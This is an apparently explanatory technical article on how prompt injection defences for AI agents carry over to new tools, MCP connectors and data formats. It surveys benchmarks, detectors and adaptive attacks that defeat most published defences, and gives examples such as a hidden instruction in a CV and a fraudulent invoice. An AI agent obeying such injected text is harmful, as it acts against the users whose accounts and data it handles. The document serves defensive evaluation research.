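# How prompt injection defences transfer to new tools, schemas and connectors

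## Prompt injection, tools and connectors

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker puts text in data the model will read, worded so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack does the most harm to AI agents, which are programs in which a model uses tools to do things such as send an e-mail, edit a file or pay a bill. Developers build and test their defences on a fixed set of tools and data formats, but agents keep gaining new ones, often through connectors, which are packaged links to outside services. Whether a defence still works on new tools depends a good deal on what the model receives when it uses a tool.

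### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant with e-mail and calendar tools to find a time to meet Dana next week and send her an invitation. The software around the model assembles one long text, the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a definition of every tool. Each definition has two parts. The tool schema is machine-readable and gives the tool's name, its parameters and their types. For example, `send_email` takes three strings, a recipient, a subject and a body. The tool description is free text that explains what the tool does and when to use it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the platform inserts tool definitions into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on.

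The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a tool's name with a value for each parameter. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits this structured request. The application's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. Here the first result might be Dana's latest e-mails. The application appends them to the context and sends the whole text to the model again. The model emits a second call, to look at the calendar, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the same loop in six steps, allowing for a document search and some reasoning before each call.

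Familiarity with a tool affects how well a model uses it, even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic publishes schemas for a handful of common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with exactly those schemas. It tells developers that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with custom tools that do the same job. This claim is about ordinary use, and Anthropic gives no figures for it. But if competence depends partly on having seen a tool's schema before, resistance to injection may well depend on it too.

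### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when they arrive through a tool, a file or a web page. An indirect attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. The assistant above is exposed in the same way to anyone who knows its user's e-mail address. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection.

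Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input directly into the text of a query, the visitor can write part of that query. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the value, and sends the value separately. The database engine takes instructions only from the command, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

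This fix can't be applied to a language model. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers put markers in the context to show where the user's request stops and an e-mail starts, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. Wang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this lack of privilege isolation, in which inputs with different levels of trust share one context and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

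David C concludes from this that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. He would rather they treat the model as "inherently confusable" and use ordinary code to limit what it can do. His argument rules out a guarantee that rests on the model alone. It leaves open how rarely a well-defended model might fail, and whether that rate would hold when the injected text comes from a tool that is new to the defence.

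### How MCP changes the tool set

Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside services. The application, or host, creates a separate client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that the service's owner or any third party may have written. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* lists three things a server can expose: tools, which are functions the model can call; resources, which are data such as file contents; and prompts, which are reusable templates. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the model picks the tools, the application attaches the resources, and the user invokes the prompts, for instance through a slash command. A server for a database might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that holds the layout of the tables, and a prompt with a few worked examples.

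A programmer who writes against a conventional web service knows its interface in advance. An MCP client discovers it at run time:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request to the server.
2. The server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool.
3. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives the model access to it.
4. The model emits a call, the client forwards it as a `tools/call` request, and the result enters the context.

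An agent can gain a new tool without any change to its code, and the Model Context Protocol does not require anyone to rerun the security tests when this happens. The protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), allows the set of tools to change over time and to vary with the credentials on the request. Two colleagues with the same assistant may therefore have different tools, and a test on one account may not cover the other. A server can notify clients when it adds or modifies a tool, but only clients that subscribe receive the notices, and some notices may never arrive. The current Model Context Protocol overview therefore advises clients to poll as well. On OpenAI's platform, the set can also grow during a task, because newer models can search a large catalogue and load more tools as they work.

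New tools add surfaces, which are channels through which untrusted text reaches the model. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) result can be plain text, an image, audio, a link or structured data, and the specification recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Tool definitions are also surfaces. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-DPT* that names, descriptions and schemas influence the model before any tool runs, so an attacker can exploit a poisoned tool description. Under the MCP design principles, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host puts results from every server into one context, where text from one server can trigger a call to another.

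The Model Context Protocol, whose main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, became stateless in a revision released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, client and server opened with a handshake and could then keep a session. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and a client can send an optional `server/discover` request to learn beforehand what a server supports. Tool lists include a freshness hint for how long a client may reuse its copy, which is five minutes in the specification's sample.

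Two smaller changes affect defences more directly. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the revision loosened the rules for schemas and structured results, and a structured result may now be any JSON value (JSON is a common text format for labelled data). A defence may therefore have to handle a wider range of formats. The other change puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a gateway can authorise or refuse the call without parsing its body. This makes enforcement easier, though someone must still specify for the gateway what a tool of that name does.

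### Four families of defence

Prompting defences change the text around untrusted data, for example by wrapping an e-mail in delimiters and telling the model to treat everything inside them as information. They are easy to add, but their effectiveness depends on how reliably the model follows the marking.

Detection defences use a classifier or a second language model to label input as injected or clean, so that the application can discard flagged input. *PIArena* (2026) describes detectors including Meta's Prompt-Guard, a fine-tuned text classifier, and AttentionTracker, which analyses attention patterns inside a language model.

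Model training changes the agent's model so that it still follows the user's instruction when the data contains another one. SecAlign, for instance, fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the intended instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

System-level enforcement restricts what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. *PVDetector* (2026) lists three ways to do this: privilege control, execution isolation, and information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and where it may go.

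Wang and colleagues sort 41 defence papers along similar lines. They count 11 on detection filters, 7 on prompting, 7 on the model's parameters or internal signals, and 16 on the execution of actions.

### Measuring a defence

Suppose a tester runs a detector over 100 tool results, 20 with an injection and 80 clean. The detector flags 18 of the injected results and 4 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of injected results that it flags, is 18/20, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean results that it flags, is 4/80, or 5%. Both rates depend on a threshold, because a detector typically scores each result and the operator chooses the score above which it flags a result.

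AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other as the threshold changes, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen injected item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The 100 results form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the injected item scores higher in 1,520 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Random guessing gives 0.5. Since AUC depends only on the ranking, a detector can keep a high AUC on a new tool while all its scores drift upwards. The old threshold then flags far more clean results than before.

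Even a low false positive rate adds up for an agent, because it reads many results during a task. At a 5% rate, if false alarms are independent, a task that needs ten clean results has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false alarm. False alarms are one source of over-blocking, the refusal or loss of legitimate content and actions.

Researchers commonly evaluate whole agents with the three measures from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of agent tasks with injections planted in the data. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.

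*CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, shows why one of these figures is never enough. An agent ran 32 AgentDojo tasks without attack and then with each of two fixed attacks, which made 64 attacked runs. With no guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of the 64 (25%) and the agent completed 23 of the 32 benign tasks (72%). One guard cut successful attacks to 4, but completed benign tasks fell to 13. A second guard did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed benign tasks. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. The rule was also tested only on two attacks whose wording never changed. An adaptive attacker would reword the injection in response to the defence, and David C warns against filters of this type because there are endless ways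 to rephrase an attack.

### An invoicing connector

Now let the assistant's user, who runs a small firm, add an invoicing connector. It is an MCP server, and none of the assistant's defences has seen it. The next time the client asks for the list of tools, `list_invoices`, `get_invoice`, `update_supplier` and `pay_invoice` join the e-mail and calendar tools in the registry. The definition of the last might look like this:

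```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay an open invoice from the company account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "account": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "amount", "account"]
  }
}
```

The schema fixes the types of the three values but does not record that the payment is hard to reverse, or that the account number should come from the firm's supplier records, never from an e-mail. MCP has an optional field for notes on a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

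The results are also awkward to handle, because `get_invoice` returns structured data that combines a free-text note from an outside supplier with the amount, due date and bank details the assistant has to act on. Even honest invoices are full of instructions, since their purpose is to request payment by a certain date into a certain account.

The user then asks the assistant to pay everything due this week. The prompting defence wraps e-mail bodies in delimiters, but not invoice notes. The detector was trained on e-mails and web pages, and the model's training against injection used other tools. The policy is the set of code-enforced rules on which calls and values the agent may use. It has entries for `send_email` and the calendar but none for `pay_invoice`. Until someone writes one, the policy can only refuse every payment or allow every payment.

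## What "unseen" means and how it is tested

A researcher who reports that a defence works on "unseen" data may mean that the defence had not seen the tools before, or only that it had not seen the wording of the attacks. The difference matters to someone about to install an invoicing connector, because only the first result is evidence of how the defence handles new tools.

### Five kinds of novelty

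The connector adds new tools, meaning functions that were absent when developers trained and tuned the defence. `pay_invoice` differs from `send_email` mainly in its effect, since it sends money out of the account. The connector also changes the data format. `get_invoice` returns labelled fields, but the detector's training data was mostly running text, so the same message from the same supplier would look different to the detector.

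Tool descriptions may also become a new attack surface. If the firm's own developer wrote the descriptions of the e-mail and calendar tools, those posed no threat, but a stranger wrote the one for `pay_invoice`. The task domain changes from scheduling to paying suppliers, which changes the legitimate text that a defence has to let through. The wording of attacks will probably change too, because an attacker targeting an invoicing system has good reason to imitate a payment reminder.

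One installation can therefore involve a new tool, a new schema or format, a new surface, a new task domain and a new wording of the attack, but these changes can also happen separately. If the e-mail provider starts returning messages as JSON, only the format has changed. If the invoicing company later adds a `refund_invoice` tool, the tool is new and almost everything else is familiar.

The distinction matters for repairs. Suppose the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice on the connector's first day. The failure alone doesn't show whether the invoice's format or a missing policy entry for `pay_invoice` caused it. If the format was the cause, converting invoices to running text before the detector reads them might help, but that wouldn't fix a missing policy entry.

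Some experiments come close to changing one of these at a time. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, presents the same page in several views. Of the attacks GPT-OSS detected, it flagged 18.49% in only one of the three text views. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) moved an identical injection from a tool's result to its description, and 35 of 78 pairs of models swapped places in the security ranking. The surrounding material also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *PIArena*, one standard attack never succeeded against the detector PromptGuard when the task was to answer questions about short passages, but succeeded 83% of the time when it was to summarise long government reports.

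*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested whether familiar wording helps a detector when the format is new. Liu found 53 of the 62 attack instructions from the InjecAgent benchmark in the published training data of PIGuard, another detector, where they all appeared as short prompts. Liu then placed all 62 inside the results of a shop's tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. The second group had only nine instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that familiar wording helped in the new format.

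### Held-out tests and adaptive attackers

All five kinds of novelty are properties of a fixed set of data. In a held-out evaluation, the tester keeps a whole dataset, tool set, format or surface out of training and tuning, then measures the defence on it. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, reacts to the defence and shifts the attack towards whatever it handles worst. Adaptation is easy to confuse with new wording, but a test set with five new attack templates contains adaptation only if someone rewrote them in response to the defence.

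*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, each chosen with the particular defence in mind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

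On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompting defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Unfamiliar tools don't explain that rise, because Nasr and colleagues used the same agent setting in which the 2% was measured. They also tested four detectors, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

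These results are for a strong attacker, to whom Nasr and colleagues gave a large computing budget and, in the tests of detectors, the detector's confidence score as feedback. An attacker who can only send invoices and wait learns much less. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker saw only whether an injection had worked, but the attack success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent defended by PIGuard still rose from 0% to 28%.

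A good held-out result can't replace an adaptive test. Suppose a defence fails on one attack wording in 200. A test of 100 random wordings would find no failures about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings at random has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. A real attacker should need fewer attempts, since each failure gives some hint about what to try next.

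Resisting an adaptive attacker also does not show that a defence will work with new tools, because an adaptive tester searches for attacks within a given set of tools. Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls by policy, was the only one of five apparently strong defences to hold up against AutoDojo's attacker on GPT-4o-mini. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that Progent lost much of its usefulness with larger tool sets, where accurate access policies are harder to write.

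A defence can fail on a new tool even when there is no attack. One of AgentDojo's banking tools returns the confirmation "Password updated.", and Liu found that PIGuard gives it an injection score of 1.00. An application that drops flagged results would fail the user's task. A search for successful attacks would miss this false positive because there was no attack.

### What each test design isolates

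Researchers can summarise a held-out test by its generalisation gap, which is the score on data like the training data minus the score on the held-out data. What the gap means depends on what they held out.

| Test design | New to the defence | Still familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual examples | Tools, formats, surfaces, domains and attack templates |
| Leave out an attack category or strategy | Wording of the attack, sometimes its goal | Tools, formats, surfaces and domains |
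| Leave out a surface | The channel | Tools, domains and wording |
| Leave out a tool domain | Tools and task domain | Usually format, surface and attack templates |
| Leave out a dataset | Whatever is peculiar to that dataset | Whatever it shares with the others |
| Move to another benchmark | Often several things at once | Anything the training data happened to include |

A random split is the weakest design, because examples from one template end up in both the training and test sets. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) studied about 460,000 attacks that contestants submitted against an e-mail assistant in two phases. They trained a classifier to predict which submissions would trigger a tool call and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of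 true cases flagged.

F1 was 0.527 under a random split, but 0.077 when training used the first phase and testing used the second. A badly placed threshold explains only part of the fall, since the best possible threshold for the second phase gave 0.137. That is barely better than flagging every submission, which would have scored about 0.12 because 6.31% of second-phase submissions triggered a tool call.

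Leaving out an attack category or strategy isolates the effect of wording better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that the detector TaskTracker was trained without some attack types, but that its training and test data came from the same datasets. Fomin instead leaves out whole datasets. For each dataset, he trains a classifier on all the others and tests it on the one left out. In one comparison, AUC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which repeats a random split several times, to 0.912 with this method.

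Such a gap is hard to attribute to any one cause, because datasets differ in format, domain and wording all at once. Eleven of the 17 datasets that Fomin held out contain only malicious or only benign texts, so a classifier can score well by recognising where a text came from. Leaving out a dataset exposes this reliance on source, but doesn't show which feature of the dataset the classifier used.

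Moving to another benchmark usually changes even more. Liu ran fifteen detectors on AgentDojo and on tool results from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The two benchmarks have different creators, domains, tools and formats (YAML in AgentDojo, JSON in τ-bench). At a 1% false positive rate, a detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench. When Liu kept AgentDojo's tasks but swapped its three attack templates for five others, Prismor caught 79.4%, so that change of wording made little difference to this detector. The τ-bench injections used yet another wording, which may have contributed to the drop, but the tools and format are likelier causes.

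A different benchmark is not necessarily unseen either. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of e-mails, tables and programming answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo at the same false positive rate. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data.

The test most similar to installing a new connector holds out whole applications from training. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all six possible training pairs. The training and test applications shared no tools, data or tasks. With improved training data, the probes flagged a median of 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

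A test like this has to specify what the defence may learn about the new application. To get the 82% figure, Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on normal tool results from the training applications. They also tried setting it on normal results from the new application, which requires no examples of attacks. The user of the invoicing connector could collect such results by running it for a few days on invoices known to be legitimate. In new applications, detection depended on how they set the threshold and which model the probe read.

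A probe can also pass a held-out test for the wrong reason. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and usually make the tool result longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline that ignores the words and uses only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text length. Its AUC in new applications was between 0.91 and 0.96. All four applications share these position and length cues, so holding out two of them can't reveal the problem. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, the baseline's AUC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.75.

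### What the benchmarks contain

Li and colleagues describe InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo as the three most common benchmarks of agent security. All three include many attacks, but they differ considerably in how many ordinary tools they expose a defence to.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 tools that return outside content, such as product reviews and shared notes, with 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each case is run twice, once with the plain instruction and once with a fixed phrase added to reinforce it, and starts after the agent has called the first tool. Each tool has a single response template with a slot for the attack, so the cases a detector is tested on vary widely in what the attacker wants but very little in the surrounding tool results.

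*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten scenarios, including finance and e-commerce, with one agent for each. It has 400 attack tools, which the attacker adds to the agent's toolkit and tries to get the agent to use, but only 20 ordinary tools. The large total is therefore weak evidence about whether a defence would let a new, legitimate tool work.

*AgentDojo* is a simulation in which the agent's calls change the contents of an inbox or a bank balance. It has 24 tools for office work, 11 for Slack, 28 for travel and 11 for banking. Each user task runs with each attacker goal from the same suite, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900. AgentDojo was meant to be extended by other researchers with attacks that adapt to each defence,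 rather than to remain a fixed test.

| | InjecAgent | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 17 | 20 | 74 |
| User tasks | 17 | 50 | 97 |
| Tools available per task | 2 | 3 | 19 to 20 |
| Steps per task | 1 | 1 to 3 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Tool results | 17 prepared templates | Text with the attack appended | YAML, generated as the task runs |
| Security cases | 1,054 in each of two settings | 400 attack tasks, 13 attack methods | 629, later over 900 |

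The table gives ranges because two papers report different step counts. Li and colleagues report one step per task for Agent Security Bench and 3.49 for AgentDojo, while *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.96 and 4.19. Paying everything due this week would be a long task by either count, since the assistant has to list the invoices, open each one, check the supplier and then pay.

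Ma and colleagues observe that most evaluations report a single attack success rate against a benchmark's fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, that rate covers 74 tools in four domains, but none of those tools are unseen if the developer used them all for tuning. For example, if a developer tries ten thresholds on all four suites and publishes the best result, every tool has influenced the choice of threshold. If the developer instead chooses a threshold on banking and Slack, freezes it, and reports only travel and office work, the result will probably look worse, but it comes from 52 tools that played no part in the tuning. It still doesn't test a new format, because all the suites return YAML, and it doesn't test new wording unless the developer also changes the attack templates.

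PIArena includes a wider range of text but does not hold out tools or schemas for testing either. Its main evaluation covers 13 sets of tasks in question answering, information extraction, summarisation, document retrieval and code. The injected instructions fall into four types: phishing, advertising, false notices that the user has lost access, and fake system failures. It also has an adaptive attack, which raised the average success rate against the defence PISanitizer from 4% to 86%. Researchers can run the same defences on InjecAgent, AgentDojo and two other agent benchmarks. PIArena ran every defence with its default settings, so whether a task was new to a defence depended on that defence's training data.

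Few of the 2026 benchmarks divide their tools into one group for tuning a defence and another for testing it. AgentDyn does not, although its three new suites could serve as a held-out test for a defence tuned only on AgentDojo. AutoDojo, which reuses suites from both, does not either. ToolHazard has 60 simulated environments for training and 28 different ones, containing 512 tools, for testing. However, Mou and colleagues generated both groups with the same pipeline, so a model trained on the first is tested on new tools, but not on tools that a different developer designed.

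## Detectors on data they were not trained on

Detectors are the easiest defence to extend to a new tool. With an invoicing connector, for example, the application passes each result to the detector before the agent reads it, and neither the agent nor its model has to change. But the detector may not judge invoices accurately, particularly if it was trained on chat prompts and e-mails. Most detectors did badly when researchers tested them on unfamiliar data. A few from 2026 did well, seemingly mainly because of their training data.

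### How detectors work

Most downloadable detectors are fine-tuned text classifiers. Their developers take a small language model such as DeBERTa, which processes text but doesn't generate it, and train it on thousands of labelled passages to score injections near 1 and clean text near 0. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard are both DeBERTa classifiers with 184 million parameters, and the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 uses a multilingual DeBERTa. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard*, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 were trained on a large corpus of known attacks. Both versions accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so an application has to split a long tool result into segments and use the highest score.

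A classifier like this can learn which words appear in attacks instead of what the attacks mean. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), which introduced PIGuard under its earlier name, found that ProtectAI's detector flagged the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because of the word "ignore". The paper's NotInject test set contains 339 harmless sentences with such trigger words. All four open-source classifiers it tested got fewer than 60% of them right.

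To reduce this bias in their own classifier, Li and Liu trained it once and fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an injection, so each one the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and added these sentences to the training data.

PIGuard's developers noticed that some formats, such as CSV files, were rare in the 20 public datasets they had collected, so they generated injections in 17 formats, including e-mail, JSON and log files. These made up only 435 of the 15,666 injections in the final training set, or about 26 per format if they were evenly spread. That may have been too few. PIGuard caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections in Liu's tests.

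Instead of training a detector, a developer can ask a general language model to judge tool results. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" in the model's first token. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks. Each tool result required a full pass through a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

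A judge's performance also depends heavily on its prompt. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that caught 93% told the model it was a security analyst, but with that prompt the judge also flagged 91% of the harmless e-mails in BIPIA.

Probes read a model's activations, the lists of numbers with which each layer represents every token. Fomin's main probe takes the activations **h** at the last token of the user's message in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which are 4,096 numbers, and calculates

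score = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This costs very little if the application already runs the model. Commercial models accessed through an API don't usually expose their activations, so a developer using one of those would have to run a smaller open model alongside it just for the probe.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

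Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out study uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections in e-mails, tables, code and tool results, along with ordinary material such as the Enron e-mail archive. Two of the datasets come from similar password games, so Fomin merged them, which left 17. For each dataset Dᵢ in turn, he calculated

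LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the probe that has seen every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric is accuracy or a similar score. AUC needs both attacks and clean text, and most of the datasets have only one of the two, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds to get a single AUC.

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 was for Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, so the fall did not appear there. The other three models showed the same pattern.

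| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

These gaps are, if anything, slightly too small for Gemma and the Qwen models, because Fomin chose which layer to read in each model by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. The one-sided datasets do not explain the whole problem. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and clean text, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

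The averages hide large differences between datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on SafeGuard, an injection dataset, but by 25.4 on another, published by a user called jayavibhav. The Enron result matters most for an e-mail assistant. The probe correctly passed 99.2% of Enron e-mails when its training data included other e-mails from that dataset, but 82.6% when it included none. At that rate, it raised a false alarm on more than one in six ordinary business e-mails.

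Choosing a different threshold helps only if the developer knows what the new data looks like. The best threshold was 0.01 for BIPIA and 0.73 for the jayavibhav dataset, so a threshold that suits one dataset can be far from the best one for another.

### Dataset shortcuts

Fomin tested whether a probe could take a shortcut by recognising a text's source, training another classifier to name each sample's source dataset. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% of the time from the output of a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for the baseline. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept.

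The attack classifier need not use this information just because it is available. Fomin therefore looked at how much the weight of each feature depended on any single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is removed. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma had a retention below one half. One feature was much more active on attacks than on clean text, which would normally make it look trustworthy, but it kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was removed. The cut-off of one half is somewhat arbitrary, and on Llama the share of features classed as shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

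Deleting the 14 features barely changed the AUC on unseen datasets, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these particular shortcuts cause the gap. A better test was to remove the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the source. This lowered performance on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the source directions should have helped if source and attack were separate signals. The two seem to overlap, so removing one damages the other.

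This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for features that reveal the source dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
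| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign samples | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to eliminating an 8-point gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and the first gave unstable results from run to run, so a better version might achieve more. But all seven rework the same data, so they can't supply examples of a format that the data lacks.

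### Production detectors and tool calls

Fomin also ran existing detectors on the injections hidden in e-mails, tables and code. Because the detectors had different false positive rates, he adjusted the probe's threshold to match its rate to each detector's.

| Detector | False positive rate | Injections detected | Detected by the probe at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
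| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, basic prompt | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

LlamaGuard's weak result is unsurprising, since Meta trained it to recognise harmful conversation, not injections. The probe easily beats LlamaGuard and the judge but loses to Prompt Guard 2 at the strictest setting, which an agent that reads many tool results would need. Two dedicated classifiers failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections with a false positive rate of 4.2%, while Deepset's caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of benign text.

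Fomin could not run Prompt Guard 2 or LlamaGuard on InjecAgent, whose cases include tool schemas and tool results. Prompt Guard 2 accepts only plain text and has no separate input for a schema. LlamaGuard requires a conversation that alternates strictly between user and assistant, which leaves out tool messages. More training would not remove these limits, because they come from the interface.

They don't prevent a detector from reading what a tool returns. Liu passed tool results to Prompt Guard 2 as plain text, and at a 1% false positive rate the larger version caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% of those in τ-bench. With the invoicing connector, Prompt Guard 2 could screen the supplier's note for suspicious wording. But it would have no structured way to learn that the note came from `get_invoice`, or which fields an outsider can write. (A developer could also run it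 over tool descriptions, which are just text.)

Telling a detector where its input came from can greatly reduce its false positives. Sheltron, a small 2026 classifier, accepts a label for the source of each text. When Liu labelled τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's YAML also lowered PIGuard's false positive rate, from 20.0% to 6.7%, without reducing the share of injections it caught. Neither change made the detectors much better at separating attacks from clean text. Even with the field names removed, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections when Liu set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

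The choice of test data can change which detector looks best. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of classifier on 694 prompts and tested them on three collections not used in training. A fine-tuned DeBERTa scored highest at separating harmful requests from ordinary instructions. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did best when the clean text came from NotInject, which contains misleading trigger words. A classifier that combined sentence embeddings with hand-written rules did best on a standard injection benchmark.

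Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses ProtectAI's classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, it outperformed the selected models on the standard benchmark but caught none of the injections in the NotInject test. None of the three collections consists of tool results, so they offer little guidance on choosing a detector for an agent, but they do show that a detector's ranking on one collection is a poor predictor of its ranking on another. *INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attacks on agents built with 19 language models, likewise found that safety classifiers designed for chat transfer poorly to injections placed in an agent's environment.

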